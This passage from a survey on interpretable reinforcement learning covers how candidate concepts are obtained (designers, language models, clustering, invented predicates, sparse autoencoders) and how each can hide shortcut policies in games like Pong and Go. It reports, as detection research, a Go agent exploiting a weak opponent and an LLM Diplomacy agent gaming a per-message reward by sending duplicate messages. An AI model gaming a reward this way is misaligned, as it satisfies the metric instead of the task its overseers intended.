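People also set the thresholds that turn numbers into yes-or-no concepts. CartPole's 12 concepts come from four numbers, with two thresholds each for position and angle and four for each velocity. A policy cannot distinguish two values that lie between the same neighboring thresholds, even if the difference matters. People choose the length of the list and the value of ρ too.

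Everything else, namely the actions, the action values and the states to compare, comes from the reference policy. If that policy relies on a shortcut, its action values could in principle reveal it. For example, two states may have the ball at the same height, but the opponent is level with the ball in one and stuck far above it in the other. An agent that follows the opponent will probably miss the ball when the opponent is stuck, so its action values will be lower in that state. DRS would then be more likely to keep a concept that distinguishes the two states, and that concept would have to involve the opponent.

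That works only if both states are in the sample. In normal play the opponent follows the ball, so it is never stuck far above a ball that is approaching the agent. Adding states and action values from LazyEnemy would fill the gap, but someone would have to know to try that variation.

It is also hard to tell why a concept was left off the selected list. In MiniGrid, DRS kept on average three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces, which the variance and greedy methods had missed. But it kept none of the ten concepts for the horizontal positions of the key and the door. These positions may rarely affect the best action, or other concepts on the list may carry the same information, and the list alone doesn't show which.

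### Candidate lists written by language models

A language model could write the candidate list instead of a designer, and might include cues that the designer would not think of. That would weaken the argument that a list can reveal only shortcuts somebody already suspected. For image classifiers, researchers commonly ask a language model which features would help to recognise each class.

The answers need checking. Debole and colleagues found "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse" in lists written for the bird photographs, along with several descriptions of birdsong, which no photograph can show. These concepts had passed the original researchers' filters. The lists were also long, with 370 concepts in one, 723 in another and at least 2,000 in a third.

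Filters mostly remove concepts that are badly worded or redundant. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) removes near-synonyms and descriptions longer than 30 characters, which reduced the average across five CIFAR-100 concept lists from 26.4 concepts per class to 17.5. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) compares the wording of the concepts and, when two are very similar, keeps the earlier one. It would keep both "ball in the lower half" and "opponent in the lower half" if their wording differed enough, no matter how often the two were true or false in the same frames.

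*Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead compares how concepts behave on pictures. If two concepts are active in exactly the same pictures and their scores are close enough, the method removes the one that contributes less to the classification. Applied to a game, this would remove either the ball or the opponent concept, but it could keep the shortcut if the shortcut were the stronger signal.

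Automatic measures of concept quality are not yet a reliable safeguard. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested one on a list of bird concepts in which a quarter of the entries were random words added for the test. Random words made up 17.9% of the concepts that the measure removed, compared with 13.7% for random removal. The paper presents this as a success, but the comparison is hard to interpret because random removal should give about 25%. More than four-fifths of the concepts that the measure removed were genuine.

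The same request can also produce different lists. *Concepts in Motion* (2025) asked the language model GPT-5 five times for concepts to classify videos of people making breakfast. The lists differed, but the choice of list had only a moderate effect on accuracy. Accuracy is therefore little help to someone looking for shortcuts who must choose between lists that would display different cues.

A good list can still lead to poor concepts if a model also labels the examples. Debole and colleagues gave several models the experts' own concept lists and compared the models' labels with the experts'. On the bird photographs, the best model had a precision of 97%, meaning that nearly all the concepts it marked as present really were. On computer-generated pictures of simple solids, the highest precision was only 32%. One bottleneck trained on automatic labels for the solids still scored 0.96 out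 of 1 on the task, close to the 0.99 of a bottleneck trained on expert labels. But it scored only 0.31 for recognising the concepts, while the bottleneck trained on expert labels scored 0.99.

The fictional robots of Skirzyński and colleagues help separate the effect of the list from that of the labels. A bottleneck using the list that annotators might have written was 71.9% accurate with automatic labels, nearly six percentage points lower than with correct labels and about the same as with the language model's list. Poor labels therefore explain at least part of the low accuracy that might otherwise be blamed on the language model's list. Leakage also affected a model with automatic labels for photographs of 25 bird species. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 44.5% when the researchers corrected all its concepts.

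One way to avoid unreliable labels is to have the language model write programs instead of descriptions. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), the programs compute features that a decision tree tests. For chess, one useful feature is the difference in material, which compares weighted counts of each side's remaining pieces. This difference would be hard to compute with a tree that tests only single squares. People can check what the feature measures by reading the program, which isn't possible with a learned detector. The method still requires the language model to propose the right feature and the input to be in a form that a program can process.

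*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to supply generic versions of relations such as "left of", whose meaning depends on the game. The agent then adjusts them while learning to play. In Kangaroo, being "left of" a ladder came to require being on the same platform. In Skiing, where the player has to steer early, "left of" a flag came to include a diagonal area above it.

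These adjustments can make the concepts more useful, but they also let the reward change what a name means. Training penalizes moving too far from the generic version. Shindo and colleagues acknowledge that a strong penalty can limit the score, while a weak one can leave the concept meaningless. With a weak penalty, "left of" could come to include a shortcut while the rule that uses it still looked harmless. The paper's maps of where each learned relation is active offer some protection, because they show readers the meaning the agent uses.

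## Concepts taken from the agent's own network

Every candidate list so far came from people or from a language model. A trained network might supply the concepts instead, because it may have learned to respond to cues that nobody thought to list. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) builds a concept bottleneck this way, without human labels, and tests it on the board game Go.

### Clusters as concepts

The method, PRISM, starts with an ordinary trained agent. Pravetz freezes its encoder, the part of the network that turns a board position into 128 numbers. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then sorts positions from many games into K groups with similar numbers. Finally, a new policy learns to play while receiving only the number of the cluster whose centre is nearest:

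c(s) = the k that minimises ‖h(s) − μ_k‖,

where h(s) is the encoder's output for position s and μ_k is the centre of cluster k. This is a strict bottleneck with one concept that has K possible values. The main experiments used 64 clusters, so the policy received at most 6 bits of information per move.

The clusters can reflect cues that no designer named, because the encoder receives the whole board and training strengthens whatever helps the agent win. In Pong, if the encoder responds to the opponent's paddle, K-means could separate screens by that paddle's position. But K-means groups states by how similar the encoder's outputs are, whether or not the states require the same action.

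Pravetz trained three agents on a 7×7 board against the program GnuGo. One used PPO, one was a deep Q-network with about a third as many rounds of training, and one learned by imitating GnuGo. Restricting the policy to clusters did not lower the scores. The PPO agent won 99.1% of its games with the restriction and 98.5% without it, while the deep Q-network won 64.1% with it and 54.5% without it. Pravetz suggests that the unrestricted Q-network did worse because it still made some random exploratory moves during testing.

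The main aim was to transfer a policy between agents by matching their clusters. Policies from the PPO and imitation agents won 69.5% and 76.4% of their games when they used the Q-network's clusters. The other four transfers won less than half.

### What the interventions measure

To check that the clusters influence decisions, Pravetz replaced the cluster number of each of 500 positions with five others in turn. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of cases, so the policy does use the cluster number. But the design already guaranteed that nothing else about the position could guide its choice, except perhaps which moves were legal. Meaningless clusters would give a similar result if the policy had learned different moves for them.

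A second test replaced the policy's moves in one cluster with random legal moves. For the most common cluster, which covered 33.0% of positions, the win rate fell from 100% to 90.6%. For another, which covered 15.4%, it fell to 51.8%. Pravetz describes this result as near the level of random play, although a random agent won only 3.5% of its games. The test is still useful for deciding which clusters to interpret first.

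In the most revealing result, which was unplanned, the imitation agent's encoder put every position it met during play into a single cluster, so its policy received the same input on every turn. The agent still beat GnuGo in 98% of games. A player cannot place a stone on an occupied point, so the policy presumably ranked moves in a fixed order and played the first legal one each turn. Pravetz acknowledges that consistent play can apparently exploit GnuGo on this small board.

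This is a shortcut in the broad sense, since such a policy would probably fail against an opponent without the weakness. The shortcut was noticed because the policy used only one cluster, and noticing it didn't require interpreting that cluster. The shortcut also makes the high win rates weak evidence that the other agents' clusters capture Go strategy.

The same procedure failed on Atari Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in play with a paddle. The PPO agent's average reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz explains that the clusters grouped frames that looked alike but required opposite moves because the ball was moving differently. Pong also depends on the ball's movement, so PRISM might fail there too.

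### Two cues in one cluster

Even where clustering produces a good policy, a cluster can combine the intended cue with a shortcut. Suppose an encoder for Pong outputs two numbers. One is 1 if the ball is above the agent's paddle and −1 if it is below, and the other does the same for the opponent's paddle. In 100 frames, the two cues disagree only twice:

| Ball | Opponent | Encoder's output | Frames |
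|---|---|---|---|
| above | above | (1, 1) | 49 |
| above | below | (1, −1) | 1 |
| below | above | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| below | below | (−1, −1) | 49 |

With K = 2, K-means looks for the two clusters with the smallest total squared distance between the frames and their cluster's centre. If it groups the frames by the ball, the centres are (1, 0.96) and (−1, −0.96), and the total is

2 × (49 × 0.04² + 1.96²) = 7.84.

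Grouping by the opponent gives the same total. Suppose the encoder responds slightly more strongly to the opponent, perhaps because the ball flickers, and outputs 1.1 and −1.1 for it. The total when grouping by the ball is then 7.84 × 1.1² = 9.49, while the total when grouping by the opponent is still 7.84. K-means therefore groups by the opponent, and a policy that moves up in one cluster and down in the other follows the opponent's paddle.

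A person naming the "up" cluster would look at example frames. In 49 of its 50 frames, both the ball and the opponent are above the agent's paddle. Ten frames picked at random would have an 80% chance of all showing both, and "ball above paddle" would seem a natural name. Choosing the frames closest to the cluster's centre would be worse, because the exception is the farthest from it. In a larger collection with the same proportions, a person would need 149 random frames for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exception.

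Four clusters would separate all four combinations here. In a real game, however, K-means might use the extra clusters for larger differences unrelated to either cue, and the person would have more clusters to interpret. A more reliable check is to move only the opponent's paddle in a frame and see whether the cluster number changes. A program could do this for every object, but it would again need a list of objects.

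A person who had named all 64 clusters might also have to name them again after a new run, because the groupings can change. When Pravetz repeated the clustering of the same data from different random starting points, the groupings had an adjusted Rand index of only 0.214, where 1 means identical and 0 means no more alike than chance. The index depends only on which positions are grouped together, so arbitrary cluster numbers can't explain any of the disagreement, although Pravetz attributes part of it to them.

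### New predicates from listed objects

*EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) also learns concepts from a trained agent, but from its actions instead of its internal features. It invents predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of particular objects, such as "the enemy is close to the player". People supply the list of objects and two functions, distance and direction. EXPIL divides the possible distances and directions into narrow ranges and turns each range into a candidate predicate.

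It then scores each candidate p for each action a on recorded play:

- Necessity is the average truth value of p in the states where the agent took action a.
- Sufficiency is the average truth value of "not p" in all the other states.

EXPIL keeps candidates with high necessity and joins neighbouring ranges into broader predicates. In Getout, a game about fetching a key and reaching a door while avoiding an enemy, the rules for jumping use an invented predicate that is true when the enemy's distance is between 4% and 8% of the maximum. Finally, EXPIL learns how much weight to give each rule.

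| Game | Human | PPO | Earlier logic agent (NUDGE) | EXPIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getout | 13.5 | 3.8 | −26.1 | 13.7 |
| Loot | 5.7 | 4.5 | −0.2 | 4.3 |
| Threefish | 2.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

EXPIL cannot introduce a feature that is absent from the original objects. Its predicates depend only on which listed objects exist and where they are, so they could not represent a lamp that nobody listed.

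It can, however, introduce a relation that nobody listed, which would help with shortcuts spread over several features. In the 100 Pong frames, suppose the agent moves up exactly when the opponent is above its paddle. "Opponent above" then has a necessity and sufficiency of 1, while "ball above" has 0.98 for both. A search that kept the best candidates could express the agent's dependence on the opponent as a single readable condition instead of a series of thresholds.

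An invented predicate has no everyday name, but its definition shows exactly what it measures, which a PRISM cluster's number does not. Readers can also find conditions worth questioning in the definitions. For example, one Getout rule for jumping over the enemy requires the door to be in a particular direction, which might be a coincidence of the agent's usual route. Reading the rules still takes effort, since the Loot agent has 101.

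### A readable policy mixed with a neural one

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, keep a policy of readable rules and add a neural network that plays from pixels. The agent chooses its action with probabilities

π = β π_neural(pixels) + (1 − β) π_logic(objects),

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that changes from state to state. In Kangaroo, readable rules also set β. They favour the neural policy when a monkey or coconut is close and the logic policy when nothing is around.

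Suppose a monkey is close and β is 0.9. If the neural policy punches with probability 0.9 and the logic policy never punches, the agent punches with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Someone who read only the logic rules would expect the agent to keep climbing.

A language model wrote the rules. The researchers deliberately didn't tell it that the player can punch monkeys in Kangaroo, shoot enemies in Seaquest or jump over barrels in Donkey Kong. The mixed agents still scored higher than the other seven kinds of agent in the comparison, probably because the neural part learned these skills.

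BlendRL can therefore use a feature that is absent from the original objects, but only inside the neural policy, where the feature has no name. The neural policy has the same drawback as the side channels in the multi-agent experiments, but readers can tell from β when the rules explain little of the decision.

Shindo and colleagues also tested their agents on versions of the three games without enemies or barrels. PPO agents scored 0 in all of them, while the mixed agents averaged between 113 and 263 points. In Kangaroo, however, removing the monkeys and coconuts also removes the conditions that favour the neural policy, so the test gives little evidence of whether that part of the agent relies on shortcuts. Keeping the monkeys but changing how they look or move would be a better test.

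### Sparse features from game agents

A PRISM state belongs to only one cluster, but a network may be responding to many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's internal values h as a longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from that list. A common form of training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ĥ is the rebuilt version and the last term penalises active entries. Ideally, each entry, or feature, responds to a single concept, so the ball and the opponent could each have their own. Peng and colleagues recommend the method for discovering concepts that researchers could not have named in advance.

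If the list of concepts is too short, a single feature can still combine correlated cues. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained an autoencoder with one feature on two artificial cues, the second of which occurred only together with the first. The feature responded to both, with the second cue contributing about a quarter as much as the first. In language models, longer lists reduced this mixing, but some remained even with 65,536 features.

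Studies of game agents have mostly looked for concepts that the researchers already had in mind. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to sort objects into buckets under one of two hidden rules. Both rules depended only on shape, although the agent also received each object's colour and position. They found features that matched the chosen shapes and buckets, and one that was active when the agent tried out a rule at the start of a game. They reported no measurements for colour or position, so their results would not have shown a shortcut based on either.

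A network's existing channels can be a better source of concepts than sparse features. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the channels matched the agent's actions better than sparse features did. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), reports that many of these channels directly represent planned moves.

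*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse features to help explain a mistake by the chess network Leela Chess Zero. The network could win immediately with a queen move, but gave it a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When the researchers switched off a feature that detected one of the player's own pawns near its king, the winning move's probability rose to 90.6%. The pawn had no obvious connection with the win, and the researchers suggest that the network overvalued defence. But they started from a known mistake, and a single position can't show that the network regularly relies on the pawn in this way.

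The closest case to an unsuspected shortcut comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and compete for territory. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a language model that earned a small reward for each message it sent during part of the game. One sparse feature picked out duplicate messages, which did not surprise them. While investigating by hand, they noticed the agent had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Another feature and a keyword search confirmed that both kinds of duplication increased late in training.

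The researchers found the diary habit by reading the transcripts, after the sparse features led them to the right place. The features also came from Gemma 3, a separate language model that processed the transcripts, rather than from the agent's own network. Nobody seems to have published a case from 2025 or 2026 in which sparse features from a game agent's own network revealed a shortcut before anyone suspected it. The method may still be capable of this, since most of these studies checked for familiar concepts.

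### The cost of naming discovered concepts

Checking 149 frames for each of 64 clusters would mean viewing more than 9,500 frames, and some clusters might have no simple name. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) studied an agent for the survival game Crafter that described each screen using some of 512 learned codes. They used importance maps to find the part of the screen associated with each code. A few codes consistently matched things such as water, grass or stone, but for most, the image regions were hardly more alike than regions chosen at random. The codes were trained to rebuild the whole screen together, so no code had to stand for one object.

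A feature's name can also be too long to be much use in a rule. DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* describes one Ms. Pac-Man feature as discouraging turning back on the way to the power-up in the bottom-left corner, but possibly favouring going up. Almost 80% of the 2,048 features in that experiment never became active, which leaves fewer to interpret.

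In chess, researchers can check a feature's proposed name against the rules of the game. Lin and colleagues found that a feature named for the player's own pawns matched its name perfectly. Another was named for the opposing queen's threats of checkmate. That name applied in only 67% of the cases where the feature was active, and the feature was active in only 10% of the cases where the name applied. Language models still could not name the features reliably.

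People can sometimes learn a concept from examples without a name for it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and showed positions illustrating them to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters got better at solving such positions. However, few games have experts of that standard available to study a network's concepts, and someone who can solve the positions may still be unable to say which cue the network uses.

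Even an accurate name only describes when a feature is active. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) therefore distinguishes naming a feature from steering, in which a researcher fixes it at a high value to test whether the model uses it. In the Pong example, steering could show that the policy depends on a feature called "ball above paddle", but it would not reveal that the feature actually follows the opponent.

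Yan and colleagues tested whether descriptions of discovered features help people. They asked 32 participants which of two Diplomacy excerpts came from later in training, with and without a description of a behaviour that had changed. Descriptions based on groups of sparse features improved accuracy in 7 of 12 cases. One description, about diplomacy in foreign languages, lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, and several of the excerpts used to test that description did not contain the behaviour.
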